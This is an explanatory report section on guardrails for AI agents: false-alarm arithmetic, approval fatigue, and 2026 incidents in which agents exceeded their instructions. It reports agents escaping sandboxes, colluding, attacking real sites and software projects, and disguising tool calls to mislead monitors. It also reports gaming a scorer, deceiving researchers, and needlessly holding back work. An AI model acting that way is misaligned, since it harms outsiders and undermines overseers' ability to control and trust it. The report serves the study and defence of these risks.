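An audit of internal controls could establish whether a developer ran the prompt injection tests it describes, kept the unfavourable results and gave anyone the authority to delay a release because of them. This would help because outsiders mostly have to take published rates on trust. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure without trying a single new attack, and the company's tests can still be too easy. A yearly audit would also often reach a model after its successor had replaced it, since Anthropic released several models in the second half of 2026 alone.

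Both schemes also apply to model developers, so they would not require an audit of a startup that sells guardrails or a travel company that connects a chatbot to its hotel database. Milliman's assistant could have run on a fully audited model and still had permission to change that database.

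## False alarms, delay and approval requests

Guardrails block harmless actions as well as attacks, slow agents down and interrupt people with requests for approval. A company may therefore know how many attacks a guardrail stops without knowing whether its agents will still be useful with it on.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is high

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them malicious, and a guardrail catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. It would raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which about ten would be real. At 30 seconds per alarm, checking them all would take about 83 hours a day, or the work of ten full-time reviewers.

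More generally, suppose a share π of actions are malicious, and the guardrail flags a share d of the malicious actions and a share f of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). When attacks are this rare, improving d from 99% to 100% barely changes this share. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one flagged action per 100,000 harmless ones.

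The chance of a wrong block also grows with the number of steps in a task, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If wrong blocks are independent and each step has probability f of one, the chance of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − f)^n. At 1% per step, a fifty-step task has about a 39% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. If any block ended the task, the company would lose that share of its fifty-step tasks with no attacker involved. The table repeats both calculations for lower false-alarm rates.

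| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Fifty-step tasks with a wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 0.05% |

The 0.4% row matches the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode on its employees' tool calls.

The arithmetic probably overstates the problem. False alarms tend to repeat, so one exception for a common harmless action could remove many. An agent can also continue a task after a block. When auto mode refuses an action, it tells the agent why, and Anthropic says that a false alarm then leads to a single retry. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of Auto-review's refusals. If the agent in the invented example recovered from half of the wrong blocks,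 it would lose 22% of fifty-step tasks instead of 39%.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a guardrail, Argus, that stops only the offending process or connection and lets the agent plan again. Across four models, Argus reduced the task completion rate by an average of just 0.7 percentage points.

### False-alarm rates on harmless work

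Many published false-alarm rates are for filters that look for harmful requests rather than hijacking. These rates are fairly low on everyday text. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary prompts, or 1.4%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter on a different collection of harmless text.

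False alarm rates rise when harmless text resembles an attack. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a filter called Granite flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts containing one word typical of injections and 10.6% of those containing three. The paper's own filter flagged none, so this weakness is avoidable. But agents often have to read text that looks like instructions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that a combined defence wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved text, mostly material such as technical documentation that describes system commands.

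Disguised attacks make the trade-off worse. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter whose training data was expanded in six rounds and whose training objective was changed once. Repeatedly, either the filter caught more disguised harmful requests but blocked more harmless ones written in the same way, or it blocked fewer harmless requests but missed more harmful ones. Across a demanding set of tests, it wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless texts and missed 15.6% of harmful ones.

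A test can also be too small to detect a troublesome false-alarm rate. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports no false alarms from its classifier on 110 harmless tool responses. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.7%, which would mean 27,000 false alarms a day in the invented example.

Checks on actions have a similar problem when the user's request is vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated checks in three coding agents. On deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks, Claude Code's check blocked 37% of the permitted actions it reviewed, Qwen Code's blocked 31% and Codex's blocked 10%. On banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, the rates were about 12% for Claude Code, 13% for Qwen Code and 0.7% for Codex. Each maintenance figure is based on 49 to 116 actions, so the exact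 percentages are uncertain. Still, both of Claude Code's rates are far above the 0.4% that Anthropic found in its own employees' work.

How much these errors reduce an agent's usefulness depends on the guardrail. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that control a physical or simulated body, an agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guardrail and 45.2% with one that wrongly flagged 26.8% of safe instructions. A better-calibrated guardrail can have a much smaller effect on task completion. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge tool calls, giving extra weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, it was judging less accurately. The model cut the average attack success rate by 77.3% in two benchmarks, while lowering task completion by 2.8 percentage points.

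### False alarms that a developer accepts

Developers sometimes choose a high false-alarm rate. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers for hacking requests to block some that are probably harmless, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

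According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries. By August it had retrained the safeguard classifier with more detailed exceptions, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests.

These classifiers guard against users who might misuse the model rather than strangers who hijack it. Blocking doubtful requests is easier to justify for misuse, because one missed request could help someone develop a biological weapon, and users whose requests are blocked still get an answer from a less capable model. An email agent that blocked every doubtful message would leave much of its work undone.

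### Delay and computing cost

Small classifiers add little delay. The one in *AgentRedBench* typically takes 39 milliseconds to check a tool response on a single processor core, while a large model takes seconds to choose its next step.

Guardrails that reason with a language model are much slower. ProvenanceGuard, from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), makes an average of 3.6 model calls per case. Each case takes 2.9 seconds with a fast hosted model or 7.5 seconds with a model the researchers ran themselves, and costs about 1.1 cents. At that price, checking all million actions in the invented example would cost $11,000 a day. A customer waiting for a chatbot would notice this delay, though it hardly matters when a coding agent works overnight.

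Token counts can understate this delay. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a defence, Tool-Guard, that uses about 1.45 times as many tokens on AgentDojo as an unprotected agent, and calls this overhead insignificant. But average task times in the benchmark's four groups ranged from 15 to 40 seconds with Tool-Guard, 6 to 12 seconds with another defence, Progent, and 34 to 82 seconds with a third, Drift.

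Red Hat argues that a fast guardrail has to be less capable than the model it protects, so it may miss a disguised instruction that the model can decode, while an equally capable guardrail slows every prompt and uses more tokens. Anthropic's two-stage check partly avoids this trade-off. Most actions skip the slower second stage, and when that stage does run, it reuses most of the first stage's computation.

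### What people see when an agent asks permission

Human approval is also a guardrail, but it works only if the person can tell what the action will do. A request to email tax documents to an unknown address is fairly easy to judge. Coding agents usually show a command, which can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short, routine-looking command to run a setup script, where approval allows whatever code the script contains. Some products give even less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the default approval requests in ChatGPT Actions and Manus provide no context for the action.

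People come to approve frequent requests by habit because nearly all of them are harmless. After someone has approved a hundred safe commands, reading the next one carefully seems unlikely to change their answer. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. The paper therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

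Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, but this doesn't prove they are careless, because perfectly attentive users would do the same if 97% of requests were safe. Tests that plant dangerous commands among the requests are better evidence of how carefully people check. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic reports that its automated check performed equally well however long the session lasted.

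Developers who review code carefully may be less careful when approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than others. Knowing the risks evidently doesn't make people careful, though the pattern may arise because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more requests.

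Clear descriptions may help people block unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action from a plain-language description blocked 60% of the unwanted ones. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they also had more reason to keep reading, because more than a third of the requests they saw were unwanted.

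### Asking less often

A sandbox can let an agent act freely within a boundary and ask for approval only when it needs to cross it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer approval requests with this approach. However, Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

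Users can also grant standing permission for a type of command, which removes both the approval request and any later check. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. Nearly all of them had a rule that allowed practically any command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python".

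Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they seem to read plans more closely. Some of those rejections probably concern quality rather than safety, though. But the user approves the plan before the agent has read everything it will encounter, so a hostile email can still change the later steps unless software enforces the plan.

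Yan tested whether people could make decisions in advance. A second group of participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Overall, the second group blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions, and the rules took so long to set up that they did not reliably save time. Yan later added some participants to this group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

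A model can also review the requests and involve a person only in doubtful cases. With Auto-review, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Anthropic says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under Claude Code's previous default. A model reviewer is less predictable than fixed rules, and it can't correct for careless people if it leaves the final decision to them. In Yan's third group, a model referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

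Agents can also ask for approval when no guardrail requires it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists asking for unnecessary approval and holding back routine work among the problems developers may need to correct.

### Tuning a guardrail or switching it off

Vendors reply that a guardrail raises fewer false alarms once the customer has tuned it to their organisation. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so it may treat an upload to the company's own storage as a leak. The company can add its storage and other services to the trusted list.

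Yang and colleagues provide good evidence for this reply. They added a statement to each maintenance request saying which objects the agent could change, such as only those belonging to a particular user, and had the three products judge the same actions again. Wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2% for Claude Code, from 29% to 2% for Qwen Code and from 10% to 3% for Codex, though the Codex change could be due to chance. The products also approved far fewer forbidden actions. Moving a threshold would normally reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Here both fell because the products now had the information they had been missing.

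A stronger judge was not a substitute for the added statements. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's check a more capable model, Opus 5.5, wrong blocks on the AgentDojo tasks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 permitted actions. The model returned a refusal in every case that needed a closer look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The researchers derived the added statements from the benchmark's answers, but a company would have to write its own and keep them up to date.

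Critics reply that users switch off protection that interrupts them, and plenty of evidence shows that they do this with approval requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reported problems, and some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustration with requests drives users to Codex's Full Access mode, where the sandbox blocks nothing.

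A guardrail that returns its refusals to the agent interrupts people less, so they have less reason to remove it. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. About 10% of Gusto's sessions now include a refusal, and Anthropic says these refusals don't slow legitimate work.

A guardrail that people leave on can protect a company better than a more accurate one that they often disable. Suppose one guardrail catches 99% of attacks when it's running but runs in only three-quarters of sessions, while another catches 89% and runs in all of them. If attacks are equally common in every session, the first catches about 74% of attacks overall, fewer than the second.

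## When the agent itself exceeds its instructions

An agent can do damage without any attacker. Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user asked. Whether a guardrail helps in such cases depends partly on why the agent overstepped.

### Hijacking, misreading and recklessness

Suppose an email agent sends a user's tax documents to someone outside. A stranger may have hijacked the agent with a message telling it to send them. Or the agent may have misread its authority. If the user said "deal with my inbox" and the accountant had asked for the documents, the agent could take the user's instruction as permission to send them. Or it may have knowingly exceeded its authority. A user might ask it to settle a tax query by tonight but forbid it to send documents to anyone, and the agent might send them anyway because it found no other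 way to finish.

A model that resists prompt injection can still exceed its instructions. Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but Anthropic also reported that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent misread its instructions or acted recklessly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. One model, Opus 4.7, could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it found and compromised a real website with the same name, according to Axios' *Anthropic's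 models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

Mythos 5 was less responsive. While repeatedly describing the internet as simulated, it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its behavior, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop.

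Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement and conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The distinction affects the remedy, because a clear statement of what the agent may do can correct a misreading but is a weaker defence against a model that finds reasons to carry on.

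### The UK institute's test

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' classifiers that block hacking. Both were common practice in such tests.

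Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it thought that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being watchful.

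The 21% rate (nine in 43) is a poor estimate of how often an agent working alone would overstep, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and used accounts it had left behind. Most of the unsanctioned actions also came from one agent's sustained effort.

AISI accepts part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its intended scope. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

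The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during each run and changed how it designs tests, and had resumed most of the work by the start of October. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default.

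### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had far less freedom to begin with. Earlier in July, the company launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate anyway. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

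Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never switched that check on.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The agents knowingly exceeded their authority, though the case partly resembled hijacking because they were acting on messages from others.

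The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI agreed on the scope with them and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the company removed nothing else important to its conclusions. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

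### Containing a red-team test

Both incidents began as safety tests and reached people who had nothing to do with the tests. Tests for prompt injection can carry the same risk, though they usually look safer because the target can be an agent with a fake mailbox. The attacking model may also be an agent, instructed to break in. If it can't reach its target, or mistakes a real company for its target as Opus 4.7 did, it may attack someone else. Security vendors that run such attacks for customers have the same problem, especially if the attacking model can reach the open internet.

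Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under rules set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should run the agent in a sandbox without internet access by default and verify this before every test. Beforehand, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and check that the task can be solved, since an agent that can't finish often looks for another way. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should alert a person and end any run that goes outside that scope.

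One rule is that testers should tell the agent not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet. In the tests that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models were told, incorrectly, that there was no internet, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends credentials that expire quickly and emergency shutdown procedures that testers have tried in advance. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) likewise says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

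Containment makes a test less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could achieve, which a sealed test may underestimate. A sealed sandbox can also fail. OpenAI's models escaped one through a previously unknown flaw, which is a good reason to monitor the test as well.

### Guardrails when the agent is the source

A prompt injection filter would have found nothing hostile in the UK institute's instructions, because the agent came up with the attack itself while trying to complete a legitimate task.

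Some stricter defences also fail to stop an agent that exceeds its instructions on its own. AttriGuard blocks only actions caused by outside text, so it would allow an action that the agent planned itself. Under the FIDES email rule, an agent that has read nothing untrusted may send anything to anyone. Both designs make sense against outside attackers, but they depend on the model otherwise doing what its user wants.

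Guardrails that evaluate the action itself work better. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Claude Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two. But a monitor that reviews the agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. This supports the design of auto mode, which withholds the agent's explanations from its judge.

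An agent may also falsify the record that a guardrail reads. METR found that agents had disguised tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident, so that the transcript showed one action while a different one ran. All the cases METR noticed were small trials, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. A monitor is therefore more reliable if it observes actions from somewhere the agent can't reach.

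Limits on access, including least privilege, still apply when the agent itself initiates an action. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. A network rule that allowed downloads from approved sites but no posting or messaging would have kept them from contacting the maintainer, whatever their reasons. AISI would have to enforce the rule outside the agent's sandbox, though, because a persistent agent will look for gaps. Both the agent's operator and the outside services it can reach need limits. OpenAI's agents used working Hugging Face credentials that they found exposed on the internet, and no permission setting at OpenAI could have invalidated those credentials.

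An agent that exceeds its instructions can also attack someone else's system from the outside. In the UK test, Mythos 5 tried to plant instructions where other people's AI tools might read and follow them. For the owners of those tools, this was ordinary prompt injection, and a text filter could have looked for the planted instructions.

### Do these tests say anything about ordinary products?

The agents in these incidents were instructed to hack into systems, unlike an assistant that summarises email. In some cases, their tasks were impossible and protections that most customers can't remove were switched off. Anthropic therefore considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and it found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

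Anthropic's search of its own records offers some support. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no case as serious as the four it already knew about. But the search covered Anthropic's internal work, so it can't show how often agents exceed their instructions when working for customers.

The argument is weaker if it depends on the models believing that nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The results show that the behaviour isn't limited to one model or one set of runs, but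 because these were still hacking tests, they don't show that it would occur in office work.

Safeguards are also missing outside tests. Anthropic gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without its hacking classifiers, and said in August that it was preparing safety practices for those partners.

Newer models exceed their instructions less often. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a further improvement in controlled tests. The tests were designed to provoke the behaviour, so 30% does not predict the rate in ordinary tasks, but it is still high for a model that has to be trusted with real accounts.

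OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to blame on strange test conditions, because the company had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was expected to be much better at working without human help, which is when staying within its authority matters most.

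OpenAI considered the overstepping, together with the deception, serious enough to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercial model, though its decision doesn't show how often the model overstepped or how much harm it could have done. OpenAI found the fault before customers did, which supports testing before release. Anthropic got no such warning from its tests of Mythos 5. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.
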